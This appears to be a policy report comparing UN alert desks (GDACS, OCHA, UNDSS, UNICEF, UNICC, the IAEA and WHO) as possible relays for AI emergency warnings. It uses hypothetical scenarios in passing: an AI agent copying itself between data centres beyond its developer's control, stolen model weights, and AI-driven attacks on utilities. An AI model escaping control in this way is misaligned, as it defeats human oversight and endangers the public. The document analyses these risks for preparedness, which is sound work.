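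GDACS publishes its estimate an average of 23.6 minutes after an earthquake. Most of that time is spent waiting for the shakemap, which can take up to 25 minutes before the system stops waiting. GDACS emails and texts its messages to anyone who has opened an account and chosen which hazards, colours and regions to hear about. The 2014 *Global Disaster Alert And Coordination System guidelines* put the number of subscribers at about 25,000. Because this is a subscription service, each ministry is responsible for making sure that someone is awake to read the messages.

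### Hazards that are harder to measure

GDACS can warn of cyclones earlier, but with less certainty. It uses forecasts from official weather centres to estimate a cyclone's effects five days before it reaches land. It looks up the alert colour in a table that combines the storm's category, the number of people in its path and the country's vulnerability. For example, a Category 3 cyclone is red if its strongest winds threaten more than 100,000 people in a country of medium or high vulnerability. In a country of low vulnerability, it can be orange at most, and only if those winds threaten more than 500,000 people. The score leaves out rain and storm surge, although both can kill many people.

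Cyclone forecasts are often off by 50 km, and an error of that size can change the number of people in danger from hundreds of thousands to zero. GDACS therefore lowers red alerts to orange if the predicted peak is more than three days away. Gomez and colleagues recommend the opposite for AI incidents, where the first decision should assume the worst that the evidence allows. Both approaches make sense, because cyclone forecasters will have a better forecast the next day, while a developer that has lost its model weights may never get a second chance to contain them.

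Volcanoes are the closest comparison to AI. No global system collects and standardises data on them, and many have no regular monitoring. JRC staff enter eruptions by hand, using ash warnings for aircraft, weekly reports from the Smithsonian Institution, the Commission's daily bulletin and press reports. Each eruption starts with a green alert. The alert turns orange once someone has activated an international response because of the eruption's possible effects, and red when the JRC's analysts expect a severe impact and deaths have been recorded. By then, many relief workers already know what the alert reports. When a volcano in Tonga erupted in January 2022, staff had to add the resulting tsunami by hand, after there was evidence that it had happened.

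Flood alerts have also depended on reports of harm. An older GDACS method calls for a red alert when more than 1,000 people are reported dead or 800,000 displaced, and an orange alert when more than 100 are reported dead or 80,000 displaced.

### Could anyone build a GDACS for AI?

An AI version would need a way to detect incidents, a measure of who is exposed, and a tested way to use both to estimate the likely harm. There are candidates for the first two.

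| What GDACS uses for earthquakes | Possible equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Seismometers and shakemaps | Developers' logs, reports from national cyber agencies, measurements of internet and power failures | Private companies hold the earliest evidence |
| Population maps | Lists of the hospitals, utilities and companies that use the affected model or software | Nobody can list every user of a model that anyone may download |
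| Records of past casualties and an index of coping capacity | Ratings of how fast a country's utilities can isolate a computer system and work by hand | The ratings would need constant testing |
| A formula fitted to earthquakes since 2006 | None yet | Too few serious incidents, and the technology keeps changing |

Sensors for AI emergencies are more a political problem than a technical one. Seismological institutes routinely share their readings, but AI developers have reasons to keep theirs private, including the risk of losing customers. If developers agreed to send automatic signals, for example when someone copies an unusual volume of data from the servers that hold a model's weights, a desk could receive a warning within minutes. Outside measurements would be easier to get. Power companies, for example, know quickly when a grid fails, but they can't tell from the failure alone whether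 an AI system caused it.

The missing formula is harder to replace. The JRC could check its earthquake model against deaths in many past events. It is also testing an automatic system for volcanoes, for which it has almost 60,000 ash warnings from 127 volcanoes over six years. Gomez and colleagues had ten documented AI incidents. A larger collection would help, but it would go out of date quickly because an AI agent released this year may be able to do things that no agent in the record could. Earthquake records stay useful for longer, since an earthquake of a given intensity does roughly the same damage to the same buildings as it did in 2006.

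GDACS can publish everything because warnings do not affect earthquakes, but in an AI emergency an opponent could read the alerts and act on them. A public alert that a particular water utility is vulnerable would help the attackers as well as the utility, and a thief who learned that a developer had noticed the theft of a model might move it. An alert system for AI emergencies would need at least two versions of each alert, one for a small group of trusted contacts and one for everyone else.

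GDACS would also need a new definition of severity. It currently rates events by the need for humanitarian aid. A theft of model weights would create no immediate need for aid, so GDACS would rate it green, the lowest level.

Relay staff could still copy the volcano method with few changes. Analysts would log incidents by hand from a short list of trusted sources, such as national cyber agencies and the larger developers, and give each incident a colour with a plain meaning. That would give governments a shared understanding of an incident already under way. Early warning would require triggers like those Gomez and colleagues propose, which can be met before anyone has died.

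### The duty officer and the disaster team

Where there are no sensors, OCHA relies on the telephone. Its Emergency Response Section in Geneva has an emergency number that a duty officer normally answers at any hour, according to OCHA's *UNDAC Handbook* (2024). The number is in the handbook, which is online, so OCHA passes the first of the six tests, at least in principle. Once a team is on its way, the line transfers to the person in charge of that mission. This makes sense for the mission, but a caller reporting a different emergency might then reach someone who is busy with the first one.

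OCHA can send a United Nations Disaster Assessment and Coordination (UNDAC) team anywhere in the world within 12 to 48 hours, free of charge, although it has cut staff since it published those times. UNDAC is a pool of emergency managers from governments and international organisations, along with OCHA staff. A government, a UN agency or the resident coordinator (the UN's senior representative in most developing countries) may ask for a team. The team usually stays for three or four weeks. It assesses the damage, helps the government coordinate foreign aid and, if necessary, sets up a coordination centre on the spot.

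UNDAC's triggers include technological as well as natural hazards, so OCHA would not need to change its rules to send a team after an AI-driven attack on a power station. OCHA can also send a team before a disaster happens, for example when a hurricane is approaching. A government that is unsure whether it needs foreign help can ask a team to come and find out.

But the teams are for places where people need relief. If a developer in California lost control of an AI agent that was copying itself between data centres, there would be nowhere useful to send a team. A few experienced emergency managers could help organise the meetings, but they could not shut down the agent.

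Responders share information on the Virtual On-Site Operations Coordination Centre (Virtual OSOCC), the part of GDACS that OCHA manages. This restricted website has about 9,000 registered users, all disaster managers from governments and relief organisations. After a major disaster, they post what they know, what they are sending and what is still missing, and a dedicated team moderates the updates. OCHA also uses the site to register incoming rescue teams and to run exercises.

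This platform is the most useful thing OCHA could lend to an AI alert system. It already has controlled access, moderators and members from many governments, so it comes closer than the UNOCC to having a current list of recipients. Most of its members would be the wrong people to alert, though, because few disaster managers can judge a report about stolen model weights. OCHA would have to recruit cyber agencies and developers, and probably give them a separate area, because 9,000 readers are far too many to keep an alert confidential.

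### Borrowing experts for chemical spills

OCHA's staff are not chemists either, but the office has responded to chemical accidents. Since 1994 it has hosted the UNEP/OCHA Joint Environment Unit, which combines OCHA's emergency network with the technical knowledge of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Governments asked for the unit, according to Benedek (2022), its head at the time. It has since organised more than 200 missions and assisted almost 100 countries after industrial accidents and natural disasters. The service still appears to be running, perhaps under a new name. *Environmental Emergencies*, a March 2026 map from the European Commission's humanitarian department (DG ECHO, 2026), refers to European support for "OCHA UNEP JET".

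A factsheet by the UNEP/OCHA Joint Environment Unit (2019) describes how the unit brings in outside experts. The affected government asks for help through a UN official in the country or region, or contacts the unit directly. Staff then alert specialists on a roster, partners who can advise remotely, or both. The chosen experts can be ready to leave within 48 hours, generally for two to four weeks, and may travel alone or as part of an UNDAC team. The government pays nothing because the unit or the expert's own organisation covers the cost.

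After a uranium mine collapsed in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2004, for example, the unit brought together specialists in mining, radiation and health to assess it, according to UNEP. Vladimir Sakharov, the unit's first chief, describes the job as getting different partners "to reach a common language". The experts use a standard method, the Flash Environmental Assessment Tool, to find the most urgent risks to people and nature, so they do not have to invent a procedure at each site.

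OCHA's duty officer has to recognise that an emergency involves dangerous materials and know whom to ring, but does not need to understand uranium. An AI version could work the same way, with a roster of specialists in model security, AI agents and industrial control systems. Most of them should advise remotely, because waiting 48 hours for someone to arrive is reasonable for a leaking tank but far too long when someone is copying a model.

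Three parts of the arrangement would be hard to reproduce for AI. OCHA has UNEP as a technical partner, and it would need an equally knowledgeable one for AI. Many of the best experts work for the companies whose systems might fail, so a roster would also need experts from universities and government institutes who could give a second opinion. The unit also acts when the affected government asks, but a government whose ministries have been hacked may find out after everyone else. An AI desk would need to be able to consult its experts as soon as a credible warning arrived, without waiting for a formal request.

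### The decision to mobilise the whole relief system

For the worst crises, OCHA's head can call for a "system-wide scale-up", which commits the main relief organisations to send more people and money than usual. The head of OCHA is also the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator and chairs the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), where UN agencies, the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement and charities coordinate their work. *IASC Scale Up Activation* (2018), a guide from the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), gives the scale-up timetable under the 2018 rules.

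Within 24 hours of the disaster, relief officials in the country send a first assessment. Emergency directors from about 20 organisations (IASC, 2024) then have another 24 hours to discuss it and make recommendations. The relief chief then calls the affected government at the highest level, and tells the Secretary-General and the UNOCC that a scale-up is under consideration. The heads of the IASC organisations must meet within 48 hours of the disaster, which leaves no spare time if the earlier steps take as long as allowed. They consider the crisis's scale, urgency and complexity, the capacity to respond, and the risk that aid will fail to reach people. They proceed with the scale-up unless someone objects, but the relief chief makes the final decision. Emergency money should follow within 72 hours of the disaster.

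Two days is quick for a decision that involves so many organisations, but too slow for passing on an AI alert. The decision is about resources and comes after the alarm has reached everyone who matters. A scale-up can also be hard to end. The rules limit it to six months, with one possible extension of three months. But the scale-up in Sudan ran from August 2023 to December 2025, according to OCHA's *The Pulse of Humanitarian Coordination 2024* (2025).

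An alert system for AI emergencies could borrow from the separate procedure for epidemics. The World Health Organization decides whether to raise the question of a scale-up, and an IASC document gives it 24 hours after informing the Secretary-General to draft the health priorities and a proposed response. The relief chief then takes over, so medical specialists assess the disease and generalists organise the logistics.

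### If an AI incident cuts off power or water

An OCHA official could fairly reply that most of these objections don't apply to relief work, which OCHA has organised for decades. If an AI-driven attack stopped the water pumps and hospital computers in a poor country, patients would need water, fuel and working equipment, whether an AI agent, a criminal or a careless engineer had caused the failure.

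OCHA could start its response before anyone had established the cause. The government or the resident coordinator would call OCHA in Geneva, and a UN Disaster Assessment and Coordination (UNDAC) team could arrive in a day or two. Relief organisations already divide their work into 11 "clusters", each with a global lead. WHO leads on health, UNICEF on water and sanitation, and the World Food Programme on logistics and emergency telecommunications. OCHA coordinates the clusters so that, for instance, the people delivering fuel know which hospital will run out first. No AI desk could do this, and creating a second relief system for disasters caused by AI would be wasteful.

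Still, the relief system has gaps that such an attack would expose. None of the 11 clusters is for electricity. Relief workers can bring generators, but a country whose grid control system has been corrupted also needs engineers who can rebuild it safely. Responders also rely on the internet to coordinate. UNDAC teams carry their own communications equipment, but the Virtual OSOCC is of little use to a ministry that cannot get online. Under the 1991 General Assembly resolution that set out OCHA's role, help also depends on the affected state's consent, and a government may not want foreigners near its damaged control systems.

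The cause of an emergency could also create a problem for the relief chief. IASC's web page *Emergency Response* describes scale-ups as a response to crises "triggered by natural disasters or conflicts". A state's cyberattack might count as part of a conflict, but a runaway agent is neither a conflict nor a natural disaster. The five criteria in UNHCR's guide do not mention causes, so the relief chief could probably ignore this problem if people were visibly suffering.

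A shortage of teams would be a more serious obstacle. UNDAC missions and scale-ups are both organised country by country, but a cyberattack could hit 20 countries in one night. Many UNDAC members work for governments that would want to keep them at home. OCHA would have to choose where to send the few teams it could assemble, possibly while the attack was still spreading.

Early warning would greatly help with that choice. Whoever receives AI alerts should therefore have OCHA's duty officer on their contact list, even if the officer cannot advise on the AI system itself. If OCHA learns at midnight that an attack is spreading through a region's water utilities, it can start finding team members, fuel and water tankers while the taps are still running, much as it does when a hurricane is two days from land.

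## Which other UN desks answer at night?

Several other UN offices are staffed overnight, but most of them protect the UN's own personnel, buildings and computers, and send warnings mainly to UN colleagues rather than governments. Their staff could still be the first to hear of a serious AI incident, since a hijacked UN email account or a blackout around a UN compound may be an early sign of a much larger problem.

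### The security department's watch room

UNDSS, the UN's security department, runs a watch room called the Global Security Information Centre (GSIC). According to the UNDSS vacancy notice *Reporting Officer*, which closed in May 2026, staff on shift receive reports from various sources, evaluate them and send them on. If they learn of a threat, they alert the headquarters desk for that region. They also write daily, weekly and flash reports for the UN Security Management System, the network of UN organisations that share security rules and information.

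Much of the GSIC's news comes from UN security officers in the field. The holder of another shift post, *Operations Assistant*, must stay in continuous contact with those officers and support headquarters during hostage-takings and other emergencies, according to a UNDSS job notice that closed in December 2024. In practice, evaluating a report probably means working out whether a road is safe or how many colleagues are missing.

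The department also has a Communications Centre. An older UNDSS notice from 2022, also titled *Operations Assistant*, places it in the same premises as the UNOCC. Its shift staff connect headquarters with field security offices, the UN organisations in the security system and each country's designated official, the senior UN official responsible for staff security there. They also evaluate incoming reports, alert senior managers and compile the department's daily report. The UNOCC absorbed the department's earlier communications centre in 2013, but the two were separate again by 2022.

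The duties of the GSIC and the Communications Centre overlap so much that one may have largely replaced the other. In December 2024, UNDSS was also recruiting a head for an "Operations Centre", who would oversee the Communications Centre's staff. An official who wanted to add AI alerts to this system would first have to find out which of the three still exist.

None of these shift posts requires knowledge of cybersecurity. The 2026 notice, for a UN Volunteer assignment, calls for three to five years' experience in a field such as politics, journalism, policing or humanitarian work, and expert knowledge of Word and Excel. The 2024 post required a high-school diploma and several years in administration, communications or security. These requirements are reasonable for a job that consists largely of dealing with field security officers, but meeting them would not help anyone judge a report about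 a runaway AI agent.

The Joint Inspection Unit (JIU), which reviews how UN organisations are run, criticised this separation in 2021. Its inspectors found that links between physical security and cybersecurity were sporadic, and that only two of the organisations they surveyed had really integrated the two. They warned, for example, that hackers might take control of a security gate or impersonate a trusted source to lure someone into danger. They suggested training some security officers in cyber threats and rewriting job descriptions to match. Judging by the 2026 notice, that advice has not been applied to the GSIC's shift staff.

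An AI alert would most likely reach UNDSS as a report of physical danger. A field officer might report that a compound's gates had stopped working, or that staff had received calls in their security chief's voice telling them to drive to an unfamiliar address. The GSIC could warn other UN offices about the fake calls within minutes, without knowing whether a person or an AI agent was behind them. But the notices mention no duty to warn the host country's government or its other residents, who might be getting the same calls.

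### UNICEF's own watch room

Some UN agencies have their own watch rooms. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, opened its Operations Centre (OPSCEN) in New York in January 1996 and has run it day and night ever since, according to UNICEF's *OPSCEN Emergency Officer (Watch Coordinator)*. Teams of "watch associates" work rotating shifts, including weekends and holidays. They monitor security events, conflicts and natural disasters, and send alerts and media summaries to UNICEF staff and offices worldwide. During a major emergency, they also support meetings of the managers in charge.

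OPSCEN is the main point of contact for UNICEF personnel in a crisis. Its staff help maintain a global list of staff contacts and the mailing lists for alerts, according to UNICEF's *Programme Associate (Watch), G-6, Fixed Term, OPSCEN/EMOPS, NYHQ*, a notice for one of the shift posts. OPSCEN probably does well on the third of the six tests, a current list of recipients, because the recipients all work for UNICEF. A list of AI contacts in 193 governments would be much harder to keep current, since nobody at the desk would hear when a ministry official changed jobs.

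The watch coordinator needs a degree in a subject such as social science, international relations or business, and experience of humanitarian work. UNICEF also values skill in mapping and presenting data. Someone with this background could quickly establish that a cyberattack had cut the power to a vaccine store and alert managers able to send a generator, but would be poorly qualified to advise on the attack itself.

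OPSCEN's first sign of an AI emergency is more likely to be a call from a UNICEF country office about hospitals without electricity than an AI alert from a government. OPSCEN produces some material for readers outside UNICEF, so it could share the news, but its published job descriptions include no step for passing an urgent report to the UNOCC.

### Who defends the Secretariat's computers?

The Office of Information and Communications Technology (OICT) is responsible for the security of the Secretariat's data and systems. Its cybersecurity service covers threats, incidents and software vulnerabilities, according to a 2026 United Nations vacancy notice for the head of the service. The post requires at least 15 years' experience in information systems or a related field, including work on secure systems, encryption and threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system).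 Someone with that experience would understand a report of an AI-driven intrusion.

It is less clear whether anyone would read the report at night. Neither the notice nor the office's public page, *ICT Security*, lists round-the-clock hours. The Secretariat may well have staff on call or pay another organisation to watch its networks overnight, but outsiders cannot tell.

Unlike the watch rooms, OICT accepts reports from the public. The UN's responsible disclosure policy lets anyone report a security incident or a vulnerability in the UN's publicly accessible systems. The sender emails the findings in encrypted form, with contact details and enough information for UN staff to reproduce the problem. If the report meets the policy's conditions, the UN promises to verify it, notify the affected parties and take steps to fix the problem.

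This policy would cover AI agents attacking a UN website, such as those that scanned the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, in 2026. It would not cover the theft of a model from a company in California, and it has no instructions for forwarding a report of such a theft to the UNOCC or anyone else.

Even for the UN's own systems, the procedure is not well suited to emergencies. The policy sets no deadline for a reply and requires the researcher to keep a vulnerability confidential for at least 90 days, unless the UN publishes it sooner. Such delays are common for software flaws because they give the owner time to repair them. But a researcher who saw an AI agent use the same flaw against the UN and a dozen hospitals would need to warn the hospitals much sooner.

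Outsiders may also struggle to work out which part of the UN owns a system. In January 2021 researchers reported a vulnerability to the UN, in a case that exposed personal details of thousands of employees. According to Security Magazine, OICT replied that the vulnerability concerned the International Labour Organization, not the Secretariat. An official at the UN Environment Programme later said that staff had taken steps to patch it. OICT's answer may have been correct, but in an emergency the sender needs someone to forward the message to the right office, and the policy doesn't commit anyone to doing that.

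UNICEF runs a similar scheme for its own systems and refers people with reports about other UN bodies to the UN-wide page. The scheme does not accept reports of phishing campaigns, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant malicious software. So a researcher who found an AI agent writing thousands of such messages to UNICEF staff would need another way to report it.

### The UN's shared cyber centre

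The UN International Computing Centre (UNICC) has the strongest technical desk, the Common Cybersecurity Operations Centre, which runs day and night for the UN organisations that use it. The General Assembly created UNICC in 1970 to provide shared computing services. UNICC is based in Geneva, but more than half of its staff work in Valencia, Spain.

That centre monitors its clients' systems directly, so it doesn't have to wait for a phone call. In 2025 it watched more than 120,000 user accounts and 100,000 devices, according to UNICC's *Biennial Report 2024-2025* (2026). The report gives the number of UN bodies covered as more than 70 in one place and 48 in another, perhaps because some of them buy only part of the service.

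UNICC's report on the cyber threats of 2024 describes how three teams divide the work (UNICC, 2025). The operations centre detects suspicious activity and assesses how serious it is. An incident response team then contains the attack and limits the damage, while a threat intelligence team studies the attackers and warns others. Together they have issued hundreds of alerts and intelligence reports. The teams can therefore assess threats and act on them, as well as pass on warnings.

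UNICC's analysts watch many organisations at once, so they can also see patterns that no single victim could. A group of attackers that UNICC calls SNIPER compromised five UN organisations and used a stolen account to enter ten. Each victim might have treated the attack as a local problem. An AI agent that attacked dozens of organisations at the same time would create a similar pattern, and UNICC might notice it before many governments did.

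In 2024 the threat intelligence team also began using a fixed series of questions to score attacks from 0 to 100 for their impact and for the attacker's sophistication. The scores help analysts find crude attacks that did a lot of harm, which usually points to weak defences. As with the flowchart from Gomez and colleagues, specialists write the questions in advance, but UNICC uses its scores to study attacks, not to decide which governments to alert.

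UNICC also has some knowledge of AI. In July 2025 it opened an AI Hub, which advises UN organisations on using AI, builds shared tools and trains staff. The Hub's staff mostly help others adopt AI and are not an emergency team, but they could probably tell a duty officer whether a developer's story made sense. The UN's cybersecurity staff have also rehearsed a little. At their 2025 conference they worked through a simulated crisis in a live tabletop exercise called "Chaos in the Age of AI", according to UNICC's *Embracing AI in Cybersecurity* (2025).

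Despite this skill, UNICC would be a frustrating place to send an AI alert from outside. It sends its own alerts to UN bodies and to members of its information-sharing network, Common Secure. UNICC's information security policy, UNICC (2025), directs personnel to report incidents to the service desk or the cybersecurity division, but sets out no such route for the public. Personnel also need the cybersecurity division's permission to give incident information to external parties. This rule is sensible for an office that holds its clients' secrets, but an analyst who traced an attack to a flaw in a national power company's software would need permission before warning the company.

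An AI alert desk should copy the way UNICC labels its public threat report. UNICC marks the report "TLP: CLEAR", a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which security teams use to tell recipients how widely they may share a document. A government that received a labeled AI alert would know at once whether it could forward it to a power company.

### Would the UNOCC hear about it?

Suppose that late on a Friday evening in New York, an AI-driven attack hits a capital city where several UN organisations have offices. A field security officer tells the GSIC that the phones are failing and that someone is imitating UN officials' voices. UNICEF's country office calls OPSCEN because a vaccine store has lost power. UNICC sees intruders using stolen accounts at six agencies and starts locking them out. Meanwhile, a researcher abroad emails OICT to say that an AI agent is attacking a UN website from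 the same internet addresses.

Someone needs to combine the information each desk now has. The UNOCC is the natural place to do this, but the published rules would send it only some of that information. Its clearest link is with UNDSS. The head of the UNDSS Operations Centre directs reporting "in coordination with" the UNOCC and others, according to UNDSS's December 2024 notice, *Chief of Section, Operations Centre*. The notice doesn't specify which reports must go to the UNOCC, or how quickly. If the two departments still share premises, someone could walk over and tell the watch officer.

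UNICEF's report might arrive by the same route, since UNICEF belongs to the security system that UNDSS runs. The two cyber offices have no published step for alerting the UNOCC. They may have an internal one, and the UN has good reasons not to publish how it responds to hackers. But according to the United Nations' *Technology Overview*, OICT answers to the UN's two management departments. The UNOCC answers to the policy and peacekeeping chiefs, so a cyber report that followed the normal chain of command would have to go up through management and across to those chiefs before it reached the UNOCC.

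The watch officer at the UNOCC could therefore know within the hour that a city had lost power without knowing that an AI agent was involved. The evidence of the agent's involvement would be with UNICC's analysts and in OICT's mailbox. If the incident were a theft of model weights that had not yet affected any UN office, probably no one at the four desks would notice it.

| Desk | Hours | Usual senders | Usual recipients | Technical staff |
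|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNOCC | Staffed day and night | Peacekeeping missions, UN offices, governments' missions in New York | The Secretary-General and senior UN officials | Political generalists |
| OCHA's emergency line | Duty officer on call day and night | Governments, resident coordinators, UN agencies | Disaster teams and relief organisations | Emergency managers, with environmental experts on a roster |
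| UNDSS Global Security Information Centre | Staffed day and night | UN security officers in the field | UNDSS regional desks and leaders, UN organisations in the security system | Security and political generalists |
| UNDSS Communications Centre (as of 2022) | Staffed day and night | UN field security offices | UNDSS managers, designated officials, UN organisations in the security system | Communications and security staff |
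| UNICEF Operations Centre | Staffed day and night | UNICEF offices and staff, news media | UNICEF managers, offices and staff | Humanitarian generalists, some with mapping and data skills |
| OICT's cybersecurity service | No published night hours | Secretariat offices, outside researchers | Owners of the affected UN systems | Cybersecurity specialists |
| UNICC's cybersecurity centre | Runs day and night | Its own monitoring systems, client organisations | UN organisations and Common Secure members | Cyber analysts and incident responders, with AI specialists elsewhere in UNICC |

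## How do the UN system's nuclear and health agencies handle alerts?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna and the World Health Organization (WHO) in Geneva each run a specialist desk, meaning a crisis desk for one technical hazard. Each desk is backed by experts on call and by rules on what states should report. The two agencies depend on governments that have promised to alert them, whereas the UNOCC gets most of its urgent news from the UN's own people in the field. Both agencies have dealt with very serious emergencies, and the records of who told whom, and when, show how far governments kept that promise.

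### A treaty in five months

The Soviet government made no public announcement for two days after the reactor explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, and by then a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September. It took effect a month later because it needed the consent of only three states. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties to the treaty, four of them international organisations.

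The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to notify the IAEA and the countries at risk "forthwith" if an accident there releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could affect safety in another country. The first message gives the nature, time and place of the accident. Later messages cover the likely cause, what has escaped, the weather, radiation measurements and any protective measures, as far as the state knows them. The state must keep sending updates until the emergency ends.

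Once the IAEA receives a notification, it must in turn inform its member states, the other parties and any other country that may be affected. Its staff therefore don't have to decide whether to pass on a notified accident, which removes much of the judgement that makes relaying alerts difficult for other desks.

The Convention doesn't set a numerical threshold for how severe an accident must be before states have to report it. In practice, governments can use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 0 to 7. British regulators, for instance, treat an event as reportable to the IAEA if it is rated level 2 or above or attracts international public interest, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Memorandum of Understanding*. The second condition is sensible because foreign governments will ask for information about even a harmless leak once it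 is on television. Article 3 of the Convention also lets states voluntarily report accidents they have no duty to report, a provision that became important in 2011.

### Who answers in Vienna

Every party must name a contact point that is available continuously, and promptly tell the IAEA when the details change. The IAEA must also provide a contact point and keep an up-to-date list of the others.

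The IAEA's desk is the Incident and Emergency Centre, which has 29 permanent experts and more than 200 other staff on standby, according to the agency's *From Preparedness to Resilience*. In normal times, the centre runs a 24-hour contact point with six kinds of officer on call: an emergency response manager, a logistics officer, and specialists in nuclear installations, radiation safety, nuclear security and external events such as earthquakes. The manager decides whether to bring in more people. In "basic response" mode, staff work in the centre by day and on-call officers answer every message at night. In "full response" mode, the centre is staffed around the clock. Many people would regard this desk as the model for AI alerts, but most of the time it has no night shift and relies on on-call officers, including a reactor specialist.

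Governments send messages through a secure website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). It has more than 1,500 users from 173 member states and 21 international organisations. The IAEA launched it in June 2011 to replace two older systems, according to World Nuclear News' *New IAEA system to streamline communications*.

Centre staff authenticate each message by confirming that it came from an official contact point. They also "verify" it, which in the agency's usage means checking that the message is clear, consistent and understood (IAEA, 2011). Neither check establishes whether a reactor is leaking. To determine that, the centre depends on the government concerned and on what its own specialists can infer.

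### Fukushima, from the first message to the relay

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan, followed by a tsunami that disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The IAEA's report includes a log of the first day:

| Time (UTC) | Since the earthquake | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 05:46 | 0 h 00 min | The earthquake strikes |
| 06:42 | 0 h 56 min | The IAEA's on-call specialist in external events warns the emergency response manager that four nuclear plants may be damaged |
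| 07:21 | 1 h 35 min | The manager reaches Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA |
| 08:06 | 2 h 20 min | The IAEA publishes its first message for governments on the secure website of the time |
| 08:20 | 2 h 34 min | The centre goes into full response mode |
| 08:45 | 2 h 59 min | A NISA message arrives that mentions only the Onagawa plant |
| 09:39 | 3 h 53 min | The IAEA asks weather centres for forecasts in case of a release from Fukushima Daiichi |
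| 09:45 | 3 h 59 min | A second NISA message mentions Fukushima Daiichi |
| 20:02 | 14 h 16 min | The IAEA publishes its first status report |

In the log, the message published at 08:06 is labelled as NISA's first, but another entry has NISA's first message arriving at 08:45. One of those entries is probably wrong, though the order of events is clear enough. An IAEA specialist who knew where the reactors were raised the alarm, and the agency rang Japan. Six minutes before Japan's message about Fukushima Daiichi arrived, the centre asked for forecasts of where a release from the plant might go.

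The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), reported faster than the Japanese government did. TEPCO told the authorities at 15:42 local time (06:42 UTC) that the plant had lost power. The government then took three hours to give the plant's name to the IAEA in Vienna, while the regulator was dealing with several damaged plants and a national disaster. According to the IAEA, Japan gave its information under the voluntary Article 3, so the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl was not handled under the duty that governments had created because of Chernobyl. The system worked as well as it did partly because Japan chose to cooperate.

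The IAEA relayed news faster with practice. The first reactor building exploded at about 06:36 UTC on 12 March, and the IAEA sent updated information to all contact points about three hours later. After the next explosion, at about 02:01 on 14 March, the IAEA sent out confirmation in 44 minutes.

Getting people to read the messages was harder. Elena Buglova, then head of the centre, writes in her slides, *IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre*, that staff asked recipients to confirm that they had read the fifth message, published at 17:03 on the first day. Staff also emailed every main and backup address in parallel. Two days later, the IAEA still had to remind all contact points that there was information on the website. According to the slides, the first government enquiry arrived at 09:29 and was answered by phone four minutes later, but the first email replies went out only between 12:50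 and 16:47.

The centre stayed in full response mode for 54 days. In all, 230 IAEA staff worked shifts there, with up to 20 on a shift in the first weeks. Some were Japanese employees who translated and kept in touch with officials in Tokyo. An AI desk would need a similar reserve of staff, including Chinese speakers who could talk to a developer's engineers overnight.

The current system handled a smaller event on 1 January 2024, when a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck Japan's Ishikawa Prefecture at 07:10 UTC. Just over an hour later, the emergency response manager received a message through USIE that six nuclear plants might be affected. At midday Japan reported that its plants were operating normally, and the IAEA says countries received this update within seconds of it appearing on the site. Most of the remaining delay is the time people need to find out what has happened.

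### Practising with the people on the list

The IAEA runs exercises called ConvEx, short for "Convention Exercise". The simpler ones test whether national contact points answer. The largest, ConvEx-3, simulates a severe accident every few years, most recently in Romania in 2025. For that exercise, the IAEA planned to activate its centre and test USIE, while governments opened their own emergency centres, shared radiation readings and coordinated protective measures across borders. The exercise lasted 36 hours and involved 85 national and international organisations, according to the NEA. The NEA's job was to collect decisions made by governments outside the accident country.

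A standing committee of international organisations prepares for these emergencies. In 2011 it had 15 members, including WHO and OCHA, and a joint plan that set out what each would do. Even so, it held its first coordination meeting about Fukushima on 15 March, four days after the earthquake.

### How WHO decides what states must report

The International Health Regulations cover far more countries than the nuclear convention. WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025) reports 196 states parties. The present Regulations date from 2005 and took effect in June 2007, according to the Bahrain Ministry of Health's *International Health Regulations (2005)*.

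Each state must have a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at all times. WHO must keep its own contact points equally accessible. Because the focal point is an office rather than a named doctor, it should remain reachable during holidays and staff changes.

Annex 2 of the Regulations is a decision tool for national officials. A single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild-type virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza goes straight to WHO. For any other event that might be of international concern, including one with an unknown cause, officials answer four questions:

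1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must notify WHO. Officials can often answer the first two on the day a cluster of patients appears, before a laboratory has identified the cause. Officials can disagree about words such as "serious", but the questions are much easier to use at night than a formula would be.

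The state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event. Under a separate requirement, national authorities should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. A government could therefore notify WHO three days after hearing of an outbreak and still be on time. The total delay could be longer if the local hospital was slow to tell the national government.

Article 9 lets WHO use reports from other sources, such as news articles, doctors' mailing lists and researchers, without waiting for the notification. WHO can keep a source's identity confidential where there is good reason to. Its staff assess the report and then ask the country to verify it. The country has 24 hours to send a first reply or acknowledgement, along with whatever information it has. If the country refuses WHO's offer to work together and the danger is great enough, WHO may share what it knows with other governments.

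States must also tell WHO within 24 hours if they find evidence of a health risk abroad that may spread disease internationally, for example through infected travellers. If a notification falls within the IAEA's field, WHO must inform the IAEA immediately. A similar rule would be useful for AI, since a report that a model had helped someone make a pathogen would need to reach WHO as quickly as it reached any AI desk.

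### The first month of COVID-19

The pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan shows the uses and limits of unofficial sources. A doctor there, Zhang Jixian, reported unusual cases to local health officials on 27 December 2019. On 31 December the city's health commission published a notice on its website about 27 cases of viral pneumonia, seven of them severe, and WHO's office in China found it there. The same day, WHO's software for scanning public sources found a post about the outbreak on ProMED, a disease-reporting service run by infectious disease specialists.

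This was a straightforward case under Annex 2. Seven patients were severely ill and nobody had identified the cause, so the answer to the first two questions was yes. But WHO learned of the outbreak from the internet before the Chinese government notified it.

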